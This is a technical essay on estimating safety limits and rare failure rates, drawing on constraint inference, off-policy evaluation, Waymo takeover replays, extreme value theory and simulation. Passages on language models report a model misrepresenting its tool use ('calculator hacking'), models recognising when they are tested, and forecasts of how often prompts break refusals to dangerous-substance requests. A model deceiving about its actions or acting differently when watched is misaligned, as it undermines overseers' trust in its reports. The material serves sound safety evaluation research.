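The lemma doesn't establish at which step the violation happens, and the program trains on the average over the whole stretch, so it can mark safe steps as forbidden. In a task where a simulated two-legged runner, the "half-cheetah", must not go too far back, none of the kept variants broke the rule at the first step, but 83% were breaking it at the last.

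To determine where the limit lies, the method uses the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, a standard test for whether a solution is the best one permitted. If a driver would gain by going further but stops, the limit must be where she stopped, because she would have gone further under a looser limit and stopped sooner under a tighter one. The KKT conditions extend this reasoning to many variables at once, and the program penalises constraints that violate a simplified version of them on the expert's recordings.

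Zhang and colleagues tested each ingredient separately. The limit learned from the imagined variants alone rejected every step in a set of mixed-quality recordings on all five tasks, while the limit learned from the KKT conditions alone was too permissive on four of them. When both were used, the share of steps permitted differed from the true share by an average of 12 percentage points, compared with 53 for the variants alone and 23 for the conditions alone. The combined limit still permitted fewer steps than the true rule on every task. On a simulated one-legged hopper, it permitted 24% of the steps, while the true rule permitted 45%.

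### How close the learned limit came

The first comparison used four mazes with hidden obstacles. Zhang and colleagues scored each method by dividing the area that was both unsafe and predicted to be unsafe by the area that was either. Their method averaged 0.707, against 0.425 for its main rival, ICSDICE, which also had access to recordings that might contain violations. If the predicted and actual unsafe regions are the same size, a score of 0.707 means that each covers about 83% of the other, and 0.425 means about 60%.

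This is good evidence that the method finds the right shape, but weaker evidence that it finds the right limit. To make the methods comparable, the researchers treated the 15% of positions that each method rated most dangerous as its unsafe region, so a method could score well even if its own cut-off was much too strict or much too lax.

The five robot tasks test the method's own cut-off. For each task, Zhang and colleagues used the learned constraint to remove steps rated unsafe from the recordings, then trained a controller on the remaining steps. They counted how many of the controller's steps broke the true rule in a 1,000-step episode.

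| Simulated task | What the hidden rule limits | Violations, ICSDICE | Violations, Counterfactual KKT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | Forward speed | 87.5 | 2.8 |
| Blocked ant | Speed of the joints | 82.3 | 15.3 |
| Blocked hopper | Angle of the foot | 110.6 | 17.6 |
| Half-cheetah | Position | 83.0 | 54.3 |
| Walker | Forward speed | 170.1 | 74.3 |

The reductions are large, ranging from 34.6% for the half-cheetah to 96.8% for the ant, but the walker still breaks its speed limit in 74 steps out of 1,000, so the limit it learned is not reliable. The constraint was learned purely from safe behaviour, but the recordings used to train these controllers also included some from policies that might break the rules.

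Counting violations alone can again be misleading. The version that used only imagined variants had no violations on the half-cheetah and the walker, because its controllers barely moved.

In a simpler test, the researchers specified the form of the rule and used the program to estimate one number in it from a single recording. For a simulated quadcopter it found the exact value, and for the half-cheetah it put the rearmost permitted position at −2.98, close to the true limit of −3.0. For the blocked ant, whose true limit was also −3.0, its estimate of −2.05 was too tight and forbade almost a full unit of safe ground. ICSDICE's estimate of −3.99 was off by a similar amount but too loose, which is more dangerous. Zhang and colleagues link their own error to the ant's recording, which fitted the conditions for optimal behaviour less well than the others.

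### When the expert had another reason

These inferences rely on knowing what the expert wanted. Suppose the driver who spends 12 minutes going round the district is dropping a child at school. A program that counts only minutes will infer that the direct road is forbidden, and a hundred more recordings of the same school run will strengthen that inference. Recordings of drivers without children at that school would correct the error, which is another reason to collect demonstrations of many different tasks.

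A mistaken expert has the same effect. If she avoids a sound bridge because she believes it is weak, the program forbids it.

Zhang and colleagues measured part of this problem by replacing the true reward with one that a neural network had learned. On the blocked ant, violations rose from 15.3 to 89.4 per 1,000 steps. A second network, trained to match the slope of the true reward as well as its value, reduced this to 67.0, but training it requires the true reward. On the half-cheetah and the ant with the speed limit, the second network did about as well as the true reward.

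Scobee and Sastry used recordings of people walking through an empty space to learn the walkers' preferences, then inferred the presence of a new obstacle from later recordings. This approach works if the preferences stay the same and somebody recorded how people behaved before the hazard appeared.

Forgone reward also cannot reveal dangers that the expert had no incentive to approach. If breaking a plate would never have helped a kitchen robot's teacher, her recordings won't show that she was avoiding it. Two of the five robot tasks are especially well suited to this kind of inference because they reward speed and the hidden rule is a speed limit.

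These scores could be computed only because the researchers knew the true limits of the simulated tasks. In *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022) add their own rules to simulated environments and train artificial experts to obey them, since nobody knows the exact constraints that human drivers obey. The half-cheetah and ant tasks work the same way. A high score shows that the method can recover a rule when an expert pursues a known reward under it, but not whether human experts behave that way.

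### Reweighting old records

Off-policy evaluation uses records of one way of acting to estimate the results of another. It requires records of the actions in question, but not a guess about what the expert wanted.

Suppose the old driver takes action a in situation s with probability μ(a|s), and a new driver would take it with probability π(a|s). There are n records, and hᵢ is 1 if record i ended in harm and 0 if it didn't. The estimated rate of harm under the new driver is

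(1/n) × Σ [π(aᵢ|sᵢ) / μ(aᵢ|sᵢ)] × hᵢ.

The fraction π/μ is called an importance weight. If the new driver would take an action three times as often as the old one did, each record of it counts three times. On average this gives the right answer, because an action that makes up a share μ of the old records gets a total weight of μ × π/μ = π, which is its share under the new driver.

The estimate is unreliable for actions the old driver rarely took. Suppose the old driver took an action with probability 0.001, the new driver would always take it, and it causes harm 1% of the time. Each record of the action then has a weight of 1,000. Among 10,000 records, about 10 will show the action, and there is a 90% chance that none of them ended in harm, which makes the estimate zero. If one of them did end in harm, the estimate is 1,000/10,000 = 10%. The estimate will therefore almost never be close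 to the true rate of 1%.

This gets worse over a sequence of decisions because the weights multiply. If the new driver is twice as likely as the old one to make each of ten choices, the whole sequence has a weight of 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Anwar and colleagues use importance weights to reuse simulated behaviour from an earlier round of training until the old and new policies differ too much.

The formula gives no estimate for an action that the old driver never took, because the weight would have zero in its denominator and there are no records to attach it to. Applying the formula anyway adds nothing to the sum for this action, so an action that always kills will look harmless. A developer can check that the weights average about 1. If the new driver would take unrecorded actions a tenth of the time, the weights will average about 0.9. This check can reveal that actions are missing from the records,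 but not how dangerous they are.

Off-policy evaluation requires overlap, meaning that the records must contain the actions of interest. Safe records lack overlap exactly where a safety limit needs testing. For example, records of drivers who always brake at 40 metres or more contain no evidence about braking at 30. Off-policy evaluation is therefore useful for choosing between policies that stay well inside the limit.

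### Replaying the moment a driver took over

In a replay, engineers put a system back into a recorded situation and compute what it would have done. Waymo, a self-driving car company, uses replays to learn from the moments when a human took over. Its test cars carry trained operators who take the wheel if they see trouble coming. This protects people, but it also means the recording doesn't show whether the car would have coped by itself.

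*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) describes how Waymo simulates what the car would have done if the operator had not taken over. The simulation starts from the car's position and speed just before the takeover, gives the driving software the recorded sensor data, and computes the next few seconds. If the simulated car would have touched another road user's recorded path, the engineers also have to simulate that road user, because a driver behind who kept going when the operator sped up might well have braked if the car had slowed down. Waymo models such reactions with programs calibrated on real collisions and near-collisions.

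The data cover 6.1 million miles with operators in 2019 and 65,000 miles with nobody at the wheel between January 2019 and September 2020, all in the Phoenix, Arizona area. More than 99.9% of takeovers led to no simulated contact. Of the 47 contacts, 18 really happened and 29 happened only in simulation. Schwall and colleagues would not expect any of them to cause severe or life-threatening injuries.

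Including the simulated contacts changes the mix of collision types as well as the total. In 14 of the 18 real contacts, another vehicle ran into the back of the Waymo car. Of the 29 simulated contacts, 23 were sideswipes or angled collisions, the kind that happens when one vehicle turns across another's path, including four of the five severe enough to set off an airbag. The difference is probably because an operator can often steer or brake out of a conflict at a junction but can do little about a car coming from behind. Anyone who looked only at the real contacts would have missed most of the side conflicts that the software could not handle by itself.

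Waymo replayed each takeover with the software that was in the car at the time. Newer software already incorporated lessons from these takeovers, so testing it on them would have made it look better than it was.

The main weakness is that, for these results, Waymo's model gave the simulated human one fixed response to each situation, while real drivers vary. At 20 m/s, a driver who reacts half a second later travels another 10 metres before braking, which can turn a near miss into a collision. Schwall and colleagues describe the simulations as "informative, but not definitive" and say that future models may produce different outcomes. The models are also proprietary, so outsiders cannot easily check them.

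*Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) says that a simulation of hard braking is informative only if the simulated car brakes as the real one does. Waymo believes that neither simulation alone nor driving alone can show that a car is ready.

### Replaying conversations with a new model

OpenAI does something similar with conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues take real conversations with an older model, remove its reply, and have an unreleased model write a new one. Another model then checks the new replies for misbehaviour, such as lying about the use of a tool or producing forbidden sexual content. The share of bad replies is their forecast of how often users will see them after release. OpenAI can check this forecast, unlike a learned robot constraint, by applying the same measurement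 to real conversations once the model is released.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering four releases. For GPT-5.4, OpenAI finalised its forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at the real rates; it examined earlier releases in retrospect. The median error was a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 might produce a forecast of 15 or 6.67 in 100,000.

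Replay was much better than OpenAI's usual tests at predicting whether a problem would become more or less common. Where the true rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases, while the usual tests did so in 7. OpenAI chose the prompts in those tests because its existing models handled them badly, so error rates on them don't represent ordinary use.

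Assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as its predecessor takes much less work than replay, and the resulting forecasts were, on average, no worse. Replay's forecasts were closer for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and for 8 of the 11 kinds whose rates changed substantially. Replay therefore helps most when a new model differs from the old one, which is when a developer most needs a warning.

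The worst error involved "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. To find the cause, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4 itself. Most of the large errors remained, so they came from differences between the replay set-up and the live product rather than changes in what users asked. With a perfect copy of the live product, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

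Replaying conversations also helps reduce evaluation awareness, which is when a model recognises or suspects that it is being tested. When asked to classify conversations, GPT-5.2 labelled 5.4% of real ones and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, compared with nearly all of the conventional tests.

Outsiders can try the method without OpenAI's private logs by using WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024 between older ChatGPT models and people OpenAI describes as volunteers. Forecasts based on WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private data.

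Replaying recorded conversations mostly misses rare disasters. OpenAI does not expect the method to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of a million, yet a service with 100 million conversations a day would produce ten such failures daily. Deliberately searching for them is more efficient, but doesn't by itself show how often they would occur.

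AI agents use tools to edit files or send requests over a network, so a replay that gave an unreleased agent live tools could cause the data leak or damage it was meant to forecast. OpenAI therefore has another language model simulate the tools' responses. It tested this on about 120,000 records of its employees' coding agents. A judge model was shown a real record and a simulated one and asked which was real. At first, it chose the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5% when OpenAI gave the simulator the original record, a copy of the code, examples of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. A rate of 50% would mean that the judge could not tell the records apart.

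The old conversations are again limited by a lack of overlap, because people ask a model for things they think it can do. If a new model is the first that could guide a novice through dangerous laboratory work, its predecessor's logs will contain few serious attempts. OpenAI's replays also leave out temporary chats, business accounts and conversations with attached files. Williams and colleagues warn against assuming that their forecasts would hold after a sudden jump in what models can do. Even a perfect forecast of how often a model gives dangerous advice would not measure how much the advice helps. Researchers study that with uplift trials, which compare people working with and without a model.

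## Records of safe operation and near misses

Replaying or reweighting a record helps developers study events that didn't happen. Developers often have simpler evidence, a long record in which nothing went wrong, and want to know how much it proves.

Suppose a system completes n independent trials without a failure, and every trial had the same probability p of failing. The chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ, which shrinks as p grows. To find the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with the record, set this chance to 5%:

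(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, which gives

p ≈ 3/n.

By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n trials without a failure is about 3/n, or 0.3% after 1,000 trials. A system that failed more often than that would have had less than a 5% chance of producing such a record. The probability that the true rate is below 0.3% also depends on how plausible a low rate was before the test began, so it isn't necessarily 95%.

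The rule works for hours and miles too. ISO 21448, an international standard for automated driving, uses it to set test distances. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) gives the distance for a test that allows no hazardous events as −ln α divided by the target rate, where α is the accepted chance of passing a car that is no better than the target. If α is 5%, the distance is about 3 divided by the target rate.

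The tester has to fix the distance in advance. Suppose the car has one hazardous event, and the developer then extends the test to 4.74 divided by the target rate, the distance required by a test planned to allow one event. A car exactly at the target rate can now pass either the original test or the extended one, so its chance of passing rises from 5% to 7.6%.

### Three billion hours without a failure

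When the target failure rate is very low, the rule of three requires an impractically long period of failure-free operation. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) takes its main example from civil aviation, which requires fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour of operation. Showing this by the rule of three takes 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years for a single computer. The requirement is reasonable because a system that just met it would still have about a 10% chance of failing at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft carries many such systems.

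In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated how long testers would wait to see one failure in a system that fails with probability 10⁻⁹ during a ten-hour flight, or 10⁻¹⁰ per hour. One copy would run for 1.14 million years on average before failing. Running 10,000 copies at once would cut the wait to 114 years, but testers can rarely afford more than ten.

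Extrapolating from their own debugging would still take developers too long. They repair a program each time it fails and use a reliability growth model to project how far each repair lowers the failure rate. Butler and Finelli fitted such a model to a program whose probability of failure per input had dropped from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. On that trend, the developers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target failure rate, and finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years because it would so rarely cause a failure.

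Littlewood and Strigini found similar diminishing returns in real test data from a command and control system. Between the 40th and 130th failures, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and gaining confidence that it hasn't requires running the repaired program for a long time without a failure.

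They make the same point with Bayesian statistics, in which an assessor starts with a degree of belief and revises it as evidence arrives. An assessor who starts with no opinion about the failure rate, and then sees t₀ hours without a failure, should put the chance of surviving another t hours at

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

When t equals t₀, this probability is one half. A system that has run for a thousand hours without failure therefore has an even chance of running for another thousand, and it would need a billion hours without failure to have an even chance of surviving a billion more. An assessor who is nearly convinced of the system's safety before the test will end up more confident, but mostly because of that earlier belief.

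In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) thought their basic message still held after twenty years. Faster computers had made it feasible to run very long tests on emulators, but confidence in the results then depends on showing that the test equipment reproduces real use and that the program checking the outputs would detect a wrong one. They also objected to readers who credited them with a fixed limit on what testing can establish, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. The limit depends on the system and on how much testing somebody will pay for.

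### Adding other evidence to a clean record

Few assessors start with no opinion at all. One who has inspected the code may be willing to say that, with probability θ, it contains no dangerous fault, while having no idea how often it would fail if it did contain one. Conservative Bayesian inference uses the belief she has and assumes the worst about the rest. If a fault exists and causes failure with probability q per trial, then after n clean trials the chance of failure on the next is

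(1 − θ) q(1 − q)ⁿ / [θ + (1 − θ)(1 − q)ⁿ].

The numerator is the chance that a fault exists, stays hidden for n trials and then appears. A fault with a large q would almost certainly have shown itself already, and one with a tiny q hardly matters, so the worst case lies in between. The term q(1 − q)ⁿ peaks at q = 1/(n + 1), where it is less than 1/(en), with e ≈ 2.718. The denominator is at least θ. The next trial therefore fails with probability below

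(1 − θ) / (θen).

If the assessor is 90% confident that there is no fault, 10,000 clean trials bring this figure down to about 4 in a million. If she is 50% confident, they bring it down to about 37 in a million. The method prevents her from making optimistic assumptions about faults she knows nothing about, but somebody still has to justify the 90%.

These calculations also assume that the trials are independent. Suppose a developer's 10,000 clean test drives consist of 100 routes, each driven 100 times. If a route that is safe once is always safe, the other 99 drives on it add no information. The record then counts as only 100 trials, and the upper bound on the failure rate over new routes is 3% instead of 0.03%.

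The same problem affects chatbots. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) estimates the number of failures after release by multiplying the number of queries by the failure rate measured in tests, and treats this as a first approximation that assumes independent queries. Dependence need not change the average, but it makes failures cluster. If somebody posts a working jailbreak (a prompt that gets round a model's refusals) on a forum, thousands of people may use it the same day, even if a test the week before found no failures.

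### What driverless fleets have shown

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), applied this arithmetic to driverless cars. To show with 95% confidence that the cars cause no more than 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, roughly the American rate at the time, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Other comparisons would take hundreds of billions of miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not establish the cars' safety before their release.

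Waymo has since covered almost exactly that distance by carrying paying passengers. According to Waymo's own figures, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel by the end of June 2026. They had about 3 crashes that caused a serious injury or a death, compared with about 58 expected for average human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. They had roughly 180 crashes with any reported injury, compared with roughly 1,020 expected for human drivers.

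Waymo doesn't report fatal crashes separately, because it has driven too few miles for a statistically meaningful comparison. At 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would average about three deaths over this distance. Even a record with no deaths would fall just short of showing with 95% confidence that Waymo's fatality rate is lower. The company can draw much stronger conclusions about serious injuries because they are more common and the difference from human drivers is so large.

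*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), covers about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024 and counts only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. It found that Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers. Results ranged from 76% lower in Phoenix to 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. IIHS could not calculate rates for other companies because only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage.

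This is strong evidence that the cars have been safer than human drivers where they operate, but Waymo could gather it only by driving them among the public. The figures also pool many versions of the software. An update that introduced a rare but deadly fault last month would barely change an average over 271 million miles, so Waymo assesses each new version separately before release.

Operators commonly limit exposure by growing slowly. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) describes how they deploy a new type of vehicle on a small scale and expand if no surprises occur. Under Littlewood and Strigini's formula, an assessor with no prior opinion would expect an even chance of a first failure while doubling the total distance driven, but about a 9% chance while adding a tenth.

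### Measuring how close it came

When drivers travelling at 20 m/s always brake 40 metres from an obstacle, counting their safe stops can't locate the shortest safe braking distance, but measuring where each car stops can. A car that stops 15 metres short of the obstacle needed 25 metres, so a single stop is enough to estimate the limit for that car on that road.

In real traffic the spare distance varies from one stop to the next, and the question is how often it will run out. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with rare extremes, answers this by extrapolating from near misses, the events that come close to the limit without crossing it. Say that a stop is a near miss if it leaves less than 5 metres, and let y be how much of those 5 metres the car uses up. For a wide range of distributions, once the threshold is strict enough, the share of near misses that use up more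 than y is approximately

(1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ).

Here σ sets the typical size of the intrusion, and ξ describes how quickly larger intrusions become rarer. When ξ is zero, the formula becomes e^(−y/σ). A collision is an intrusion of the full 5 metres, so its probability per stop is the share of stops that are near misses multiplied by the formula's value at y = 5.

Suppose 50 of 10,000 stops are near misses, and σ is estimated at 0.5 metres. With ξ = 0, the predicted collision rate is 0.005 × e^(−10), or about 1 in 4.4 million stops. With ξ = 0.2, it is about 1 in 49,000. With ξ = −0.1, the formula reaches zero at exactly 5 metres, so it predicts no collisions. An estimate of ξ from 50 near misses has a standard error of about 0.14, so we can barely distinguish these three cases.

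Applying the rule of three to the same 10,000 clean stops would only show that the collision rate is probably below 1 in 3,300. Near misses can support a far stronger claim if collisions develop the same way and just go further. But when a child runs out from behind a parked van, the car may hit her without any increasingly close calls beforehand. In a test car, the safety operator may also take over partway through a near miss, so engineers have to replay the log to estimate how close the car would have come.

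### Approaching the limit in steps

A tester who can choose the conditions can start somewhere she knows to be safe and move towards the limit, using each measurement to decide how far the next step may go, instead of waiting for near misses. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui et al., 2015) presents an algorithm for doing this. It uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates an unknown smooth function from a few measurements and calculates how uncertain the estimate is.

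The tester has to supply a safe starting point, the lowest acceptable value h of some safety measure, and a bound L on how fast that measure can change. The algorithm treats a new setting x′ as safe if, for some setting x that it already counts as safe,

l(x) − L × |x − x′| ≥ h,

where l(x) is the lowest plausible value of the safety measure at x. Even if the measure falls as fast as it possibly can between x and x′, it stays acceptable. From the settings that pass, the algorithm tries the most uncertain one among those that might turn out to be the best or might enlarge the safe set. Sui and colleagues prove that, with high probability, it never tries an unsafe setting, as long as the assumptions about smoothness and measurement noise are correct.

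In the example of the car at 20 m/s, the safety measure is the spare distance after stopping, and its lowest acceptable value is zero. The tester can measure the spare distance to within 1 metre, and assumes that braking 1 metre later reduces it by at most 1.5 metres. Braking at 60 metres leaves 35 metres to spare, so she can count on at least 34. She may therefore brake up to 34/1.5 ≈ 22.7 metres later, at 37.3 metres. That stop leaves about 12.3 metres, which allows her to try 29.8, then 27.3, then 26.4. Because of the 1-metre uncertainty, the steps shrink and never get past 26 metres, so she ends up with a limit that is 1 metre too tight, without causing a collision.

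If she had assumed that each metre takes away only 0.8 metres, the first step would have taken her to 17.5 metres, and the car would have crashed. The bound L therefore has to come from somewhere other than the test, such as the physics of braking. The method also can't cross a dangerous gap to reach safe settings on the other side, so it may find only part of the safe region.

Engineers approach a limit in this way when they load a nuclear reactor. A reactor becomes critical when its chain reaction sustains itself, and they want to know how much fuel this takes before they reach it. They place a neutron source in the core and count neutrons as they add fuel rods. If each neutron leads on average to k new ones in the next generation, the source's neutrons multiply by a total factor of

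M = 1 + k + k² + … = 1/(1 − k).

M grows without bound as k approaches 1, which makes it awkward to extrapolate, so the engineers plot its inverse, 1/M = 1 − k, which falls to zero at the critical point. If 1/M is 0.75 with 100 rods, 0.50 with 200 and 0.25 with 300, a straight line through the three points reaches zero at 400, and the engineers have located the limit while still 100 rods short of it.

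A real plot may curve, so engineers add only part of the remaining fuel, measure again and redraw the line. A curve that falls slowly at first and then steeply is dangerous, because the early points make the limit look further away than it is.

Near-miss statistics, safe exploration and reactor loading all require a measurable quantity that changes predictably as a system approaches its limit. Software often has no such quantity. Littlewood and Strigini point out that an engineer can design a structure for more stress than it will ever meet and trust it under normal stress, because its behaviour changes continuously with the load. A program usually fails because of a specific, non-obvious combination of events, and may work perfectly until that combination occurs.

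### Forecasting rare answers from a language model

A language model may look just as unpromising, because each answer is either harmful or not. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) is about harmful outputs with probabilities as low as 10⁻⁹, which are impractical to measure by plain sampling.

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so one that refuses a dangerous request may still comply once in 10,000 attempts at the same prompt. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call the chance of complying the prompt's elicitation probability. They found that it often changes predictably. It can show how close a prompt comes to breaking the model's refusals even when every answer in the test was harmless.

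The forecast works as follows:

1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each test prompt and convert it to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
2. Take the ten highest scores. For each, estimate the share S of prompts that score higher.
3. Fit a straight line, log S = aψ + b.
4. To forecast the highest score among n prompts, find the point on the line where S = 1/n, which is ψ = −(log n + b)/a.

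Suppose the line puts the top prompt in 100 at a score of −2 and the top prompt in 1,000 at −1.5. These scores correspond to elicitation probabilities of 0.06% and 1.1%. Each tenfold increase in the number of prompts adds 0.5 to the score, so the top prompt in 10,000 should elicit the behavior about 6.6% of the time, and the top prompt in 100,000 about 19%.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory and corresponds to ξ = 0 in the near-miss formula. Jones and colleagues have therefore assumed a value for ξ, which was hard to estimate for the car.

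Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on Anthropic's Claude models, using prompts that asked for instructions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Another model wrote 100,000 prompts for each substance. To reduce computation, most experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which a program can calculate directly from the model's word probabilities. From test sets of 100 to 1,000 prompts, they forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts.

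The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value in 72% of cases across all settings, and in 86% of misuse forecasts that extrapolated from 900 prompts to 90,000. They were too low, which is the dangerous direction, in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

Jones and colleagues also ran a smaller, more realistic experiment in which Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote out full answers. In 75% of cases, they correctly forecast whether any prompt would succeed more than half the time.

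The combined risk across many prompts can be high even when the worst-case probability for any single prompt is low. If 100,000 prompts each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of getting at least one is about 63%. Jones and colleagues observed this effect in their data.

These results show that refusals can weaken gradually enough to forecast, at least up to 90,000 prompts of the same kind. Forecasting for billions of prompts would require a much longer extrapolation. The experiments also left out attackers who adapt to the model, who worry developers most.

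In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) later took real prompts marked as toxic from the public WildChat collection and forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters.

They show that this can happen when the true scores curve upwards away from the line, or when a rare kind of prompt is missing from the test set. No statistical method can fix the second problem. If one prompt in 10,000 uses a trick that is absent from the test prompts, the top ten test scores may contain no information about how well the trick works. A tester could instead steer the sampling towards failures, as *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) does, but Schwarzer and Niekum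 warn that deliberately inducing many severe failures may be dangerous even in a test.

They propose changing the model to make the forecast accurate. During training, they repeatedly split a set of prompts into a small test set and a large stand-in for real use, make the forecast from the first, and adjust the model to reduce the error on the second. They tried this in a game in which the model must never reveal a password. About 0.3% of the prompts were especially strong attacks, so a test set of 44 usually contained none, while the stand-in set of 891 usually contained at least one. On new passwords, training cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. On the toxic prompts, a version that changes the model as little as possible cut this error by a factor of 3.2.

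A model can also become more predictable by becoming more dangerous. In one run without safeguards, the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of leaking the password rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. Schwarzer and Niekum's main method therefore discards any part of the training signal that would raise a prompt's risk score.

The score covers only the first token (a word or part of a word), so the model might still learn to leak the password later in its reply. The researchers checked for this by sampling 8,064 longer replies from a model with 4 billion parameters. Before training, the model leaked the password in 388 of them, including 170 where the leak came only after the first token. After training, it leaked the password in none of them.

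## Testing in simulation

In a simulator, a tester can cross the limit without hurting anyone. She can have a simulated car travelling at 20 m/s brake 24 metres from an obstacle, record that it hits the obstacle at 4 m/s, and try again from 25 metres. She can repeat this at every speed and on every surface to approach the edge of the unsafe set from both sides.

The first step is to build the simulator. According to *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020), the tester needs a safety property, which defines failure precisely enough for a program to check. She also needs a disturbance model, which lists what the surroundings may do to the system, such as a gust of wind or another driver's swerve, and how probable each disturbance is. The simulator turns a sequence of disturbances into a sequence of states. The tester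 can treat the system as a black box, which helps because large neural networks are generally too big to analyse from the inside.

Once these are set up, she can look for any failure, look for the most likely one, or estimate how often failures happen. A mistake in the set-up affects all three. For example, if the disturbance model contains no black ice, the simulated car will never skid on it.

### Simulators that contain the answer

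A collision simulator uses known physics to compute the harm. It needs only the car's speed, the strength of its brakes and the position of the obstacle, all of which engineers can measure without a crash. Nobody has to enter 25 metres as the shortest safe braking distance at 20 m/s.

Other simulators only label some states as harmful. For example, nothing happens to Zhang and colleagues' simulated half-cheetah when it moves backward past −3.0, because that limit is just a number the researchers chose.

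Many simulators do some of each. One of Corso and colleagues' examples is a rule that two aircraft must never be within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same time. A flight simulator can compute how often aircraft break this rule. But two aircraft 499 feet apart haven't collided, and the number of violations is no evidence that 500 feet is a better limit than 400 or 800.

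Labelling simulated outcomes is a serious problem when the limit is in doubt. Suppose a developer wants to know how much cleaning fluid a robot may spray in a closed room. Her simulator can compute the concentration in the air, but the concentration that makes people ill has to come from toxicology. If she enters the figure she already believed, every run will be labelled by that figure, even if it is wrong. A simulated conversation with a language model has the same weakness if a second model labels the answers as dangerous or harmless, because nothing in the simulation computes whether an answer would help a real attacker.

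### The cost of plain random sampling

The simplest way to estimate a failure rate is to draw disturbances with their natural probabilities, run the simulator and count the failures. If the true probability is p and the tester makes n runs, the standard error of her estimate, as a share of p, is

√[(1 − p)/(np)] ≈ 1/√(np).

Estimating a failure rate with a standard error of 10% of its value takes about 100 failures. If the rate is one in a million, that means about 100 million simulated runs, and about one estimate in three will still be off by more than 10%. Getting within 10% in 95% of cases takes about 384 million runs. Showing only that the rate is probably below one in a million takes far fewer. By the rule of three, 3 million runs without a failure are enough.

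Testing in simulation can be expensive. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, tested the driving software of a commercial self-driving truck in 2,000 plain simulations, which took about 26 hours, or 47 seconds each. None ended in a collision. At that speed, 100 million runs would take one machine about 150 years and cost about $1.6 million at the researchers' rate of $1.20 an hour. The developer would then have to repeat the tests for the next version of the software.

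### Importance sampling

Importance weights, which can adapt old driving records to a new driver, also let a tester sample failures more often than they naturally happen. In a simulator, she chooses how often each disturbance occurs. If a run x has natural probability P(x) and she draws it with probability q(x), she counts it as P(x)/q(x) of a run.

Suppose a car crashes only when the road is icy and another car cuts in. Each happens independently in one run in 1,000, so the crash probability is one in a million. The tester makes each happen in half her runs. A quarter of the runs now end in a crash, and each crash has a weight of

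(0.001/0.5)² = 4 × 10⁻⁶.

On average her estimate is 0.25 × 4 × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻⁶, which is correct. She needs 300 runs for a standard error of 10%, compared with 100 million before.

Suppose the car also crashes whenever a child runs out from behind a van, which happens in 9 runs per million. The true crash rate is then about 10 in a million. The tester hasn't thought of this, so her sampler produces children at their natural rate. There is a 99.7% chance that none appears in 300 runs, in which case she will estimate a rate of about one in a million, with an apparent error of 10%, when the true rate is ten times higher. If a child does appear in a run with a dry road and nobody cutting in, that single crash has a weight of about (0.999/0.5)² ≈ 4. It raises her estimate to 4/300, or 1.3%, over a thousand times too high. Her estimates would average to the true rate over enough repetitions, even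 though almost every one of them would be far from it.

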